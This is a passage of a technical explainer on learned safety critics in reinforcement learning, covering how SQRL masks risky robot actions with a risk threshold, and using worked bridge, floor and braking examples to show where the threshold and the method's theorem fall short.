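# Masking unsafe actions with a learned safety critic in reinforcement learning: the risk threshold and how it fails

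## What a safety critic estimates and how a threshold uses it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earned more. Errors are harmless in a video game, but a walking robot that learns this way falls over, perhaps hundreds of times, and a fall can break the robot or hurt somebody. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to keep such failures rare, both in the finished controller and during learning, where this is harder.

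One simple approach uses a safety critic, a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. The designer sets a threshold, ε, and the agent may take only actions whose estimated risk is at most ε. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) brought the approach to wide notice with an algorithm called SQRL. Whether the rule keeps a robot upright and still lets it make progress depends on the critic's estimates.

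### A robot that may fall

A four-legged robot crossing a wet floor can serve as an example. Its state, s, is everything the controller can read at one moment, here the joint angles, tilt and speed. An action, a, is a set of motor commands for the next fraction of a second. The policy, π, gives each action a probability in each state, π(a | s). After every action the robot receives a reward, such as the distance it has just gained. An episode is one attempt, from a standing start until time runs out or the robot falls. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less.

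The robot must also explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. If it always repeated its best gait so far, it would never find a better one. But some of the untried actions make it fall.

To learn about falls, the robot needs a label for them. The failure indicator I(s) equals 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and a tilt sensor can supply it. As Srinivasan and colleagues observe, engineers can easily recognise that a robot has fallen or dropped an object. Specifying in advance which states and commands lead to such failures is much harder, so the safety critic has to learn this.

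### The recursion

Suppose the robot takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. An episode in which it falls after N steps scores γ_safe^N, where the safety discount γ_safe is between 0 and 1, and an episode with no fall scores 0. The safety critic's value Q(s, a) is the expected score. If γ_safe were 1, every fall would score 1, and Q(s, a) would be the probability of falling.

In a failed state N is 0, so the score is 1. In any other state the fall is at least one step away. After that step the robot is in a new state s′, draws an action a′ from π, and has N − 1 steps left, so one factor of γ_safe comes out of the average:

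Q(s, a) = 1, if I(s) = 1

Q(s, a) = γ_safe · E[ Q(s′, a′) ], if I(s) = 0

Here E is the average over the next state and the next action. The recursion contains no rewards, so the critic gives equally risky steps the same value, whether they gain a metre or nothing.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) mention a probabilistic reading of the discount in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. If the episode stops harmlessly with probability 1 − γ_safe at every step, the discounted risk is the probability of failing before that happens. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, similarly read the discount of their own safety filter as an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten steps for a discount of 0.9. The discounted value can never exceed the true probability of failure, so a threshold of 0.1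 does not in general mean a one-in-ten chance of falling. Critics built on reachability analysis or barrier functions, two tools from control theory, are even further from estimating probabilities. *EigenSafe* (2025) objects that the scores they learn need not correspond to the actual probability of staying safe.

### Learning the estimate from falls

The robot has no exact model of the floor or of its own legs, so it cannot compute the average in the recursion and uses recorded transitions instead. For each transition, the learner computes the target I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · Q(s′, a′) and adjusts the critic, normally a neural network, to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and that target. Using the critic's own estimate for the following step in the target is called bootstrapping.

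For example, a robot trips, staggers, tips over and lands on the floor. γ_safe is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, each update moves an estimate all the way to its target, and the updates run in the order of the events. The first pass raises the estimate for tipping over to 0.9, and the second raises the estimate for staggering to 0.81. The estimate for tripping stays at 0 until the third pass, when it rises to 0.729. The learner can replay stored transitions, so three passes don't require three real falls. Bootstrapping also spreads errors to earlier states, because a wrong estimate for staggering becomes part of the target for tripping.

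Each update to the network also shifts the targets it is trained to match. Most implementations therefore compute the targets from a second, slower copy, called the target network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes the usual method for an ordinary reward critic. After each update, the copy moves a small fraction of the way towards the current network, for instance 0.005, so the targets change gradually.

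A classifier trained to recognise unsafe states from the current state alone would only reproduce the tilt sensor, detecting a fall once the robot was on the ground. The critic has to assign a value to the scuffed foot several steps earlier, which is why Srinivasan and colleagues chose dynamic programming, the step-by-step recursion above.

A safety critic can also be a classifier that predicts whether a failure will occur soon. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, also using a simulated four-legged robot. They label each recorded state by whether the robot got through the next H steps without a fall, and train the critic to predict the label. Because the labels record what happened, the critic's own errors do not enter its training targets. However, someone has to choose the horizon H.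 Ju and colleagues found that longer horizons dealt better with slowly developing falls but were harder to train, and could make the robot over-cautious when conditions differed from those in training.

### Whose risk?

The recursion draws a′ from a policy, so the critic estimates risk under that policy. Suppose the robot steps onto a wet patch. It then falls in 2 out of 100 episodes if a careful policy takes over, and in 60 out of 100 if a reckless one does. Ignoring the discount, the same motor command has a risk of 0.02 under the careful policy and 0.60 under the reckless one. A threshold of 0.1 permits the command only under the careful policy.

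This causes problems when the critic learns from old data. Early in training the policy is close to random, so its data contains many cautious actions followed by dangerous ones. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on all the data, old and new, becomes too pessimistic, because it overestimates the risk of a cautious action when dangerous ones came after it.

The designer can choose a′ in roughly three ways. If a′ is drawn from the unmasked policy, the critic estimates the risk for a robot without a mask, which is too high for a robot that will have one. If a′ is drawn from the masked policy, as in SQRL, the estimate describes the robot that will actually walk, but the mask and the critic then depend on each other and have to converge together. If a′ is the action with the lowest estimated risk, the critic estimates the risk under the most careful continuation possible, which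 is too low for any robot that later acts less cautiously.

### The action mask

Given the estimates, the masked policy is

π_mask(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z(s), if Q(s, a) ≤ ε

π_mask(a | s) = 0, if Q(s, a) > ε

where Z(s) is the total probability that π gives to the permitted actions in state s. Dividing by it makes the surviving probabilities add up to 1 again. With four actions and ε = 0.10 the robot on the wet floor might face these (invented) numbers:

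| Action | Distance gained | Estimated risk | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 cm | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Short step | 10 cm | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Long step | 30 cm | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Jump | 50 cm | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |

The two permitted actions had a total probability of 0.40, so renormalizing multiplies each one's probability by 2.5. A short step remains three times as likely as standing still. The average estimated risk drops from about 0.17 to 0.05, and the average progress drops from 25 centimetres to 7.5. Raising ε to 0.20 permits the long step again, which raises average progress to about 19 centimetres and average estimated risk to 0.10. If ε is 0.005, no action passes. Z(s) is then zero, so the formula is undefined and the agent needs a fallback action. This is usually the action with the lowest estimate, which here is standing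 still.

The mask also determines what data the robot can collect. If the critic mistakenly gave the jump an estimate of 0.08, the mask would allow it, and the robot would sometimes jump, fall, and collect data showing that the estimate was too low. If the long step is harmless and its estimate of 0.15 is too high, the mask blocks the step, so the robot never takes it from this state and can't collect the data that would reveal the error.

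Real motor commands are continuous, so they cannot all be listed. Instead, the agent usually draws several candidate actions from the policy, scores each with the critic, discards those above ε and executes one of the rest. All the candidates may be discarded by chance, even when permitted actions exist. If the permitted actions have 5 per cent of the policy's probability, ten independent candidates will all miss them about 60 per cent of the time, and a hundred will all miss them less than 1 per cent of the time.

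Several other methods are closely related to masking. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by what they do to the agent's action. It deals with checks derived from a trusted model, which may reject safe actions but never pass unsafe ones, but the same categories work for learned critics. Masking removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Action replacement lets the policy propose an action first and executes a different one if the proposal fails the check. If the substitute were always to stand still, the robot in the table would do so with probability 0.70. Projection executes the permitted action nearest to the proposal, so long steps and jumps both become short steps, whose probability rises to 0.90. A penalty in the objective makes risky actions less rewarding but doesn't forbid them, so all four actions remain available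 while the agent learns.

Masking and projection affect exploration differently. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection makes the agent explore the edge of the permitted set disproportionately. At that edge, a small underestimate by a learned critic is enough to let an unsafe action through. The literature uses the word "projection" loosely. Srinivasan and colleagues call their mask a projection in the sense that it maps the whole policy onto a safe one, whereas Ju and colleagues shift the individual action.

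### States with no way out

An irrecoverable state leads to failure whatever the agent does, though it is not itself a failure. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a maximum braking rate of 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, the failure indicator is still 0, but neither braking nor accelerating can prevent the collision. Thomas and colleagues introduce irrecoverable states with a similar example.

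Half a second earlier, the car was 30 metres away and braking would still have prevented a crash. Holding the speed for that half second used up 10 metres. The mask has to forbid holding the speed at 30 metres, because at 20 metres every action ends in a crash. Full braking is still useful as a fallback at 20 metres, since it cuts the speed at impact to about 9 metres per second. A discounted critic will tend to select it, because when a crash is unavoidable, the action that delays it longest has the lowest value.

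The failure indicator doesn't show which states are irrecoverable, because that depends on the dynamics. If the road is slippery and the brakes manage only 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance doubles to 50 metres and the car at 30 metres can no longer stop in time. Thomas and colleagues therefore assume only that failure follows an irrecoverable state within some bounded number of steps, and they don't ask the engineer to mark those states. For the car, the stopping time limits how far ahead anyone needs to look.

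In an idealised case, the exact threshold matters very little for catching such states. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) study deterministic systems and a critic that assumes the best possible continuation. Their critic gives safer states higher values, with a reward of 1 for every step survived. Converted to the safety critic's scale, the value is 0 for every state from which the agent can stay safe for ever, and at least γ_safe to the power H for every irrecoverable state, where H is the longest that an inevitable failure can take to arrive. With H at 10 and a discount of 0.99, that lower bound is 0.90, so any ε from 0 up to just below 0.90 separates the two groups perfectly. Tan and colleagues use a threshold equivalent to 0.5.

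On the wet floor there is no such gap, because slips are random and the robot's later steps are not optimal, so values fill the whole range between 0 and 1. Whether a state is irrecoverable also becomes a matter of degree. To allow for noise, Eisele and colleagues count a state as viable if some policy avoids failure over a finite horizon with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is another number the designer has to choose.

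### An older bound on risk

Geibel and Wysotzki defined the main quantity fifteen years before SQRL. They called it the risk of a state under a policy, meaning the probability of ever entering an error state from there. They showed that risk follows the same kind of recursion as a return, with a signal of 1 for entering an error state and 0 for everything else. They rejected using a large negative reward for errors instead, because it leaves the probability of an error unknown. In their example of a chemical plant that may explode, the return is the plant's yield, and including the cost of an explosion in the same number seemed inappropriate to them.

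They placed an upper bound, ω, on this risk and searched for the policy with the highest return within this bound. Their algorithm maximises the expected return, weighted by ξ, minus the risk. It starts with ξ at zero, which produces roughly the least risky policy and tests whether the bound is attainable. Then it raises ξ in small steps, relearning the policy each time, until the risk of some relevant state exceeds ω.

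In their test on a six-by-six grid, error states lined two of the edges and each move went astray with probability 0.21. They set the risk bound ω to 0.13. The least risky policy had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest return had an average value of 0.46, but its risk exceeded the bound in two cells. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64. The resulting policy lay between these two, and its risk was within the bound in every cell outside the error states.

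This is a penalty in the terms used above. Geibel and Wysotzki note that, when return and risk share one discount factor, the weighting is equivalent to subtracting 1/ξ from the reward on entry to an error state. A ξ of 0.64 would correspond to a penalty of about 1.6, in a grid where reaching a goal earns 1. The search sets the size of the penalty, and ω determines when the search stops. No step blocks an individual action, so during learning the agent may enter error states as often as its exploration takes it there. SQRL instead applies the bound to each action during learning.

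## SQRL: a learned mask for walking and in-hand manipulation

SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning, has the robot do most of its falling early, when falls do little harm. Srinivasan and colleagues compare this to children learning to walk, who fall constantly, mostly in safe places, and have some sense of balance by the time they start to run. A robot can make its early mistakes in simulation, at low speed or with a person standing by. It then uses the safety critic learned in this practice to mask unsafe actions while it learns a harder task, where falls do more damage.

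The critic can transfer to a new task because its recursion contains no rewards. The chance that a stumble ends in a fall does not depend on whether the robot is rewarded for walking at 0.3 or 0.4 metres per second, but it does depend on the floor, the robot's body and the policy, all of which can change between tasks.

The practice task and the target task have the same states, actions and failure indicator, but their rewards, starting states and dynamics may differ. A failure ends the episode in both tasks. In the target task, the agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected failures below ε. Srinivasan and colleagues want this limit to hold throughout learning as well as for the final policy.

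Benjamin Eysenbach, one of SQRL's five authors, also co-wrote a 2017 paper on a related method. In that method, the robot learned an additional policy for returning to its starting position, which took over whenever a learned value dropped below a threshold. SQRL doesn't need this policy because its mask removes risky actions before the robot can take them.

### Pre-training, where the robot may fall

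SQRL learns to maximize reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous motor commands. SAC trains a policy together with two ordinary critics that estimate return, and it gives the policy a bonus for entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. Google's *Soft Actor-Critic* (2019) explains that the bonus can make learning less sensitive to its settings and reduce the data it needs. The bonus also helps SQRL's safety critic, which needs examples of actions that end in falls, because a varied policy tries many actions, including some of these.

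Pre-training alternates between learning the practice task and learning about risk. In the pseudocode, the robot first acts for a fixed number of steps using its ordinary policy without a mask. Every transition is stored in a large replay buffer, and SAC updates the policy and the two reward critics as the robot acts. If the robot falls, it starts again.

Then the mask goes on. The robot completes a handful of episodes in which the current safety critic filters its actions, and these episodes go into a separate, smaller buffer. The learner uses this small buffer to adjust the safety critic towards its bootstrapped targets, and the cycle begins again. It runs for 500,000 steps by default, for a million in the hardest task and for 50,000 in the easiest. (The paper's running text describes the mask as active throughout pre-training, whereas the pseudocode leaves it off while the robot learns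 the task.)

SQRL masks the robot's actions even in a setting where falls are harmless, because the critic needs a particular kind of data.

### The data dilemma

A critic can learn about falls only from data that contains them, and reckless policies produce plenty. But their data also makes careful actions look dangerous, as in the wet patch example. With SQRL's default settings, γ_safe = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, it takes little of this data to block a harmless step. Suppose a careful step is harmless if the robot stays careful afterwards, and that an early, almost random policy always falls on the next step. Each reckless continuation in the buffer then contributes a score of 0.7², or 0.49, to the careful step, and each careful one contributes 0. If half the stored continuations are reckless, the estimate is about 0.25, which is above ε, so the mask forbids the step. The mask allows it only when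 the reckless share drops to about a fifth.

Srinivasan and colleagues call this a dilemma, since discarding the reckless data would also discard most of the falls. They address it with the small buffer, which holds only recent episodes of the masked policy, so a careful action in the data is usually followed by others.

To keep very safe actions from dominating the data, Srinivasan and colleagues also change how the robot picks its actions in these episodes. It draws candidates from the policy but keeps only those whose estimated risk is just below ε. In the wet-floor table, with ε at 0.10, the robot would choose the short step (0.06) over standing still (0.01). Srinivasan and colleagues reason that such actions are the most informative about where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies.

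This is a good way to find underestimates, but overestimates above the threshold remain hard to correct. The robot may well take a harmless long step while practising without the mask, but that transition goes into the large buffer, which trains only the policy and the reward critics. In the masked episodes, it doesn't take the step unless no candidate passes. The estimate for the long step can then fall only indirectly, when the network learns that slightly shorter steps are safe and generalises to longer ones.

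### Fine-tuning under the mask

The robot begins the target task with the pre-trained policy and critic. The mask now filters its candidate actions at every step, while SAC continues to update the policy using the new task's rewards.

Srinivasan and colleagues also depart slightly from the formula for the mask when they choose among the remaining candidates, because they weight each one by its log probability under the original policy. The candidates already come from that policy, so picking uniformly at random among the permitted ones would reproduce the masked policy. Any further weighting towards likely actions favours them twice.

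They also add a safety term to the policy's objective. Leaving out the details of the entropy bonus, the policy maximises the average of

r(s, a) + entropy bonus + ν · (ε − Q(s, ã))

where a is the action the robot executed and ã is a proposal from the policy before masking. The weight ν is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts as it learns. If the proposals have an average estimated risk above ε, ν rises, and if the average is below ε, ν falls. The unmasked policy on the wet floor had an average estimated risk of about 0.17. With ε at 0.10 the bracket is −0.07, so ν grows, and the growing penalty shifts the policy away from jumps towards shorter steps. Geibel and Wysotzki fixed one weight, relearned the policy and only then moved the weight. In SQRL the weight and the policy change together.

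The mask already forbids risky actions, but it can only choose among the candidates the policy proposes. The penalty is there to keep most of those candidates inside the permitted set. However, the penalty applies to the policy's average risk, while the mask applies to each action. With a threshold of 0.1, a policy that proposes an action with risk 0.05 half the time and one with risk 0.15 the other half satisfies the penalty term exactly, yet the mask still discards half its proposals.

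The pseudocode for fine-tuning updates the policy, the entropy weight and ν, but not the safety critic. As written, the robot learns the new task using risk estimates from the old one, and a fall in the new task does not correct them. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest further study of queries outside the critic's training data.

Pre-training can turn out better or worse by chance, and this may matter a great deal later. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) gives an example from a related method, which switches between a goal-seeking policy and a pre-trained safety policy instead of masking. The agent made no mistakes in three runs of exploration with one of the pre-trained safety policies, but more than 25 with the worst one. In a pole-balancing task, all the mistakes happened while the safety policy was already in control, because the agent had switched to it too late.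 The proposed remedies include training the safety policy further during exploration, a step that SQRL's pseudocode omits for its critic.

### What the default numbers allow

Srinivasan and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and γ_safe = 0.7, except in the two-dimensional task, where γ_safe is 0.65. They note that the right values depend on the task and largely determine how the final policy behaves. They tune both values during pre-training because testing thresholds on the target task would be unsafe.

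With a discount of 0.7, the critic gives little weight to falls more than a few steps away. If an action is certain to lead to a fall in six steps, its value is 0.7⁶, about 0.12, and the mask blocks it. If the fall is seven steps away, the value is 0.08 and the action passes. An action with an even chance of a fall in five steps also passes. An action that may make the robot fall at once, but is otherwise harmless, passes if the chance of a fall is 14 per cent or less. These results hold even for a perfectly accurate critic.

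Whether a six-step range is enough depends on how early a fall becomes inevitable. In the idealised setting of Tan and colleagues, where the critic assumes the best possible continuation, a threshold of 0.1 catches every irrecoverable state that leads to failure within six steps. If a robot takes longer to topple, its fall can become inevitable while all the critic's estimates are still below the threshold. In the SQRL experiments, the quadruped's episodes last up to 500 steps.

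Some outside evidence suggests that a discount of 0.7 is too low. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) tests SQRL's rule for training the critic on two small control problems with known answers. In one, a particle must stay between two points on a line, and in the other, a car moving at constant speed must steer into a circle. A discount of 0.9 did better than 0.7. At a threshold of 0.1, raising the discount from 0.7 to 0.9 would extend the range from six steps to 21.

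Both problems in this test are deterministic and the critic had to judge an optimal safety controller, so every safe state has a true risk of exactly 0. Any estimate above 0 should therefore mark a state as unsafe, but the learned critic's ability to separate safe from unsafe states depended heavily on the threshold. For this reason, *Safe Autonomous Racing* reports a measure that needs no threshold, the chance that a random unsafe state gets a higher estimate than a random safe one. By this measure SQRL's rule did reasonably well on the particle and worse on the car. A rival rule, which learns from the distance to the boundary instead of from failures, came close to a perfect score on both, though it also had more information. The data came from a random policy, so the test is weak evidence about SQRL's masked episodes. It does show that a critic can rank states tolerably well and still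 give a poor mask if the threshold is wrong.

### Three simulated tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the complete algorithm in simulation only.

In the simplest task, called the drunk spider, the agent has to reach a fixed goal in two dimensions while noise in its movements makes it sway. A narrow bridge between two pits of lava leads straight to the goal. The agent can also go around the pits, which takes longer but avoids the danger of falling in.

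The walking task uses a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. It practises at 0.3 metres per second and then has to run at 0.4 without falling. In a variant, the target speed stays the same and the friction under the feet rises by 25 per cent, so the dynamics change instead of the reward.

In the last task, in-hand manipulation, a simulated robot hand with five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom has to turn a cube to a given orientation. It learns quarter turns in four directions, and fine-tuning then adds an eighth of a turn to each. Dropping the cube counts as a failure.

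The most direct comparison is with plain SAC, pre-trained and fine-tuned in the same way but without a safety critic. Among the other baselines, worst cases policy gradients learns a distribution of possible returns and optimises the predicted worst case. An ensemble version of SAC uses ten reward critics to estimate the return cautiously. Constrained policy optimization adds a penalty for breaking a constraint. To implement Geibel and Wysotzki's method, Srinivasan and colleagues reused the pre-trained SQRL policy and turned the safety critic's estimate into a penalty, scaled by a Lagrange multiplier.

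In the crossing, every method eventually found a good policy, but only SQRL was safe while learning, falling about 1 per cent of the time. The quadruped fell around 5 per cent of the time under SQRL and about three times as often under plain SAC. The hand dropped the cube least often under SQRL, but plain SAC earned a higher return.

The quadruped's 5 per cent fall rate is not comparable with the default ε of 0.1, because ε limits a discounted score and the fall rate is not discounted.

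For the quadruped, the mask improved both safety and reward. Plain SAC's performance dropped sharply at times during fine-tuning, mainly because it tried new policies that made the robot fall, and a fall ends the episode and any chance of further reward. With the mask, the robot explored mostly among safe behaviours and learned faster and more steadily. The cube task showed the opposite effect, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe the masked policy there as sometimes overly cautious. The critic may have overestimated the risk of hand positions that rarely came up in quarter turns, or the larger turns may really be risky, in which case a correct critic would have blocked them too. Telling these apart would require measuring how often the blocked actions lead to a drop, which the paper does not do. In their closing discussion, they claim better task performance on only one task.

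The size of SQRL's apparent advantage also depends on the baseline. In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), a version of SAC with a tuned penalty for violations performed better than SQRL on other control tasks.

### Two thresholds at the lava pits

In principle, ε lets a designer decide how much risk a robot may take. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in the crossing, where the agent's choice between the bridge and the detour shows how much risk it accepts. They set the movement noise to 0.2, twice its usual value, and compared thresholds of 0.05 and 0.2. The agent took the long way round both pits with a threshold of 0.05, but went straight between them with a threshold of 0.2, despite the noise. They saw the same two behaviours in several trials.

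This qualitative experiment covers two values of ε in the simplest of the three tasks, and its result is a drawing of the paths. Srinivasan and colleagues give no fall rates, so readers cannot check whether the agent on the bridge stayed within the allowed risk. It is also unclear whether intermediate thresholds would produce intermediate behaviour. With only two routes available, the agent might switch abruptly between them at some value between 0.05 and 0.2, and a small error in the critic near that value would then determine the route.

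### Too many rejections

The mask also rejects too many actions at the beginning of training, according to an appendix of the paper. The critic is too pessimistic at that stage and rates most actions as likely to fail, so the mask rejects most of the safe actions that would have led to more reward.

Because of this, the experiments depart from the theory by taking the next action in each training target from the unmasked policy instead of the masked one. The safety theorem therefore applies to a critic trained differently from the one in the experiments, and it also assumes that the critic is accurate.

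Computing the critic's targets with the unmasked policy overestimates the risk to a masked robot. On the wet floor, the average estimated risk was about 0.17 without the mask and 0.05 with it. With γ_safe at 0.7, an action that brings the robot into that situation has a target of about 0.12 if the next action comes from the unmasked policy and about 0.03 if it comes from the masked one. At a threshold of 0.1, the mask would forbid the action in the first case and permit it in the second. Using the unmasked policy probably makes training more stable, since the targets no longer depend on which actions a partly trained critic rejects. The overestimate should also shrink as the policy learns to propose fewer dangerous actions.

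Srinivasan and colleagues compared quadruped runs with and without online training of the safety critic, in which the critic trains on fresh episodes as learning proceeds. With online training, the robot fell less often on average in pre-training and earned significantly more reward in fine-tuning. They attribute the higher reward to a less pessimistic critic, meaning one that overestimates risk less.

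When no candidate passes the threshold, SQRL uses the usual fallback, the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that such actions typically steady the robot and limit the reward it can collect for the rest of the episode. They don't explain why the effect lasts so long, but it's probably because a robot that has just steadied itself is in almost the same state a moment later. It draws similar candidates with similar risk estimates, and again none passes. If the critic's estimates stay fixed during fine-tuning, this cycle ends only when a candidate happens to pass or the policy gradually learns to propose different actions.

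A count of failures does not reveal this problem, because a quadruped that stops after 100 steps and stands still for the other 400 has completed the episode without a fall. The paper doesn't report how often the mask was empty, so we can't tell how much of the low failure rate, or of the lower return with the cube, comes from robots that had stopped doing the task. The fallback action may also be unsafe. It has the lowest estimated risk among the candidates, but that estimate is still above ε, so the threshold no longer limits the risk in that state.

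The mask can be empty because the threshold is fixed, even when the risk estimates are exactly right. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) discusses the same problem for shields that compute their probabilities from a model, and recommends the same fallback, the safest action available. It also describes a relative threshold, which compares each action with the best one in the same state. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the best action avoids failure with probability 0.75. The fixed rule permits actions that avoid failure with probability at least 0.6, while the relative rule lowers that minimum to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The relative mask is never empty, because the best action always passes, but it is more lenient in more dangerous states. If the best action avoids failure with probability 0.5, the fixed rule with its fallback permits only that action, while the relative rule also permits actions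 that fail with probability as high as 0.7.

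## A bridge and a detour worked by hand: what the threshold promises and how errors break it

We can't tell whether SQRL's agent stayed within its threshold on the lava crossing, because we don't have its fall rates. A smaller version of the same choice is simple enough to calculate in full.

An agent stands on a river bank, with its goal on the far side. A bridge gets it there in three steps, but on each step the agent has a 4 per cent chance of slipping into the river, which ends the episode. A detour takes nine steps and carries no risk. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and every step takes away 1 point.

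### What the threshold allows and what it costs

The agent survives all three steps of the bridge with probability 0.96³, about 0.885, so the bridge's risk is about 0.115. The crossing takes 2.88 steps on average because a fall sometimes ends it early. The bridge's expected return is 8.85 − 2.88, or about 5.97. The detour returns 10 − 9 = 1.

Assume that the critic's estimates are exact and, for now, undiscounted. With ε = 0.1, the mask blocks the bridge, so the agent takes the detour and earns 1 point. With ε = 0.2, the mask allows both routes, and an agent trained to maximise return takes the bridge.

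The stricter threshold lowers the agent's return by 4.97 points per trip and prevents 11.5 falls in 100 trips, which is a loss of about 43 points per fall prevented. Blocking the bridge isn't worthwhile if a fall does less damage than that on top of the lost goal, but it probably is if a fall wrecks an expensive robot. The threshold doesn't account for this tradeoff, so an ε of 0.1 would still enforce the detour if it took ninety steps, for a return of −80.

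The abrupt switch that seemed possible at the lava pits occurs here. At a slip chance of 3.4 per cent per step, the bridge's risk is 0.099, just below the threshold ε = 0.1, so the mask allows it. At 3.5 per cent the risk is 0.101, so the mask blocks the bridge and the expected return drops from about 6.1 to 1. Near that point, a critic error of 0.002 is enough to change the route.

Even an exact threshold limits the risk of only one trip. Over ten crossings of the original bridge, the agent has about a 71 per cent chance of falling at least once. If a single fall can break the robot, the number of practice trips therefore matters as much as ε.

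### Adding the discount

SQRL's critic discounts, by default with γ_safe = 0.7. A fall on the first step then scores 0.7, on the second 0.49 and on the third 0.343. Weighting each score by the chance of falling on that step gives the bridge's value:

0.7 · 0.04 + 0.7² · 0.96 · 0.04 + 0.7³ · 0.96² · 0.04 ≈ 0.059

The mask now permits the bridge at ε = 0.1, although the bridge's risk is still 0.115 and the critic has made no error. The designer could lower ε to 0.05 to block it again, but no single conversion from risk to ε works for every hazard. The value would be 0.081 if all the risk fell on the first step and 0.040 if it all fell on the third. An ε of 0.05 would block the first bridge and permit the second, though both are equally risky.

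A simple formula gives the distance at which the mask stops reacting. A certain failure N steps ahead has the value γ_safe^N, and this exceeds ε only while

N < ln ε / ln γ_safe

For SQRL's defaults the limit is 2.303 / 0.357, or about 6.5 steps. Other settings give these look-aheads, in steps:

| γ_safe | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 22 | 15 |
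| 0.99 | 298 | 229 | 160 |

Raising ε makes the mask tolerate more risk and detect failures fewer steps ahead. If a failure will happen only with probability p, ε / p replaces ε in the formula, and if p is below ε, the mask never responds to the failure. To detect a failure that is certain to happen L steps later, the designer needs γ_safe = ε^(1/L), which is about 0.995 for the 500-step episodes of SQRL's quadruped. The drawback of such a high discount factor is that information about a fall has to pass back through hundreds of bootstrapped targets, and so do errors.

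A small, constant hazard is harder to catch than one distant failure. Suppose the bridge has no end and the agent has a 4 per cent chance of slipping on every step. Its value Q satisfies Q = γ_safe · (0.04 + 0.96 · Q), because after a safe step the agent faces the same future again. Solving this gives 0.028 / 0.328, or about 0.085, which is below the threshold ε = 0.1. The mask therefore allows every step, yet the agent has about a 98 per cent chance of falling within 100 steps. With these settings, the mask allows any constant hazard up to about 4.8 per cent per step.

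The value 0.085 is still a correct probability if episodes stop at random, which is how Geibel and Wysotzki interpret the discount. With a discount of 0.7, fewer than 3 in 100 such episodes last more than ten steps, but the agent on the endless bridge walks much further.

### SQRL's theorem and its assumptions

The discounted risk is at most the threshold ε in any state where the mask allows at least one action, provided the critic is exact for the policy the agent actually follows, including the fallback. The risk in such a state is by definition the average of the critic's estimates for the actions the agent may take there, and each estimate is at most ε.

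SQRL's theorem goes further, stating that every policy the agent passes through while learning the target task has a discounted failure probability below ε. It assumes that the critic is exact, that every transition into a failure state has a probability of either zero or more than ε, that the pre-training data cover all the states and actions the agent meets in fine-tuning, and that every safe state offers some action with a non-zero chance of leading to another safe state. Srinivasan and colleagues say they need these assumptions for the analysis and don't make them in the experiments.

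The bridge violates the assumption about transitions, since 0.04 lies between 0 and 0.1. Any world with small, persistent hazards also violates it, presumably including the noisy lava crossing in SQRL's tests.

The proof also has a gap here. The assumption compares the probability of an immediate failure with ε, but the critic's value for that failure is the probability multiplied by γ_safe. An action that makes the agent fall at once with probability 0.12 and is otherwise harmless satisfies the assumption, but its value is 0.084, so the mask lets it through. To close the gap, the smallest non-zero failure probability would have to exceed ε / γ_safe, about 0.143.

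With that repair, the theorem supports a stronger conclusion than the one stated. The mask removes every action that could cause a failure on the next step, so the agent never fails as long as at least one action always remains. But the threshold then only separates harmless actions from dangerous ones, as in the deterministic systems of Tan and colleagues, and any value between the two groups would work equally well. A designer who wants to accept a 5 per cent risk and refuse a 15 per cent one needs a theorem that covers environments where actions can carry such risks.

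The assumption about safe actions is too weak. If every available action on a rotten plank ends in the river with probability 0.9, the remaining 10 per cent still counts as "some chance of a safe next state", so the assumption holds. The assumption about transitions also holds, because 0.9 is greater than ε. Yet every action has a value of at least 0.63, so the mask permits none of them, and the agent falls nine times out of ten. The theorem requires an action that the policy sometimes proposes and whose estimated risk is below ε. The closing lines of the proof in the SQRL appendix state this condition, but it doesn't follow from the assumptions. Whether it holds also depends on the threshold. If the undiscounted bridge were the only way forward and the agent couldn't stop, ε = 0.2 would satisfy the condition and ε = 0.1 would violate it.

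Coverage is hardest to achieve in the situations SQRL is meant for, because a robot that has only walked at 0.3 metres per second has little experience of the joint speeds it needs at 0.4. Coverage is also not enough if the dynamics change, because the critic in the theorem is exact only for the practice task. Suppose the agent practises on a drier bridge with a slip chance of 2 per cent. An exact, undiscounted critic learns a risk of 0.059. On the wetter bridge the agent meets the same states and takes the same actions, but the true risk is 0.115, so a threshold of 0.1 allows a crossing it should block.

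### A mask that contradicts its critic

Sometimes no exact critic exists, because the mask depends on the critic's risk estimates, and the correct estimates depend on which actions the mask allows.

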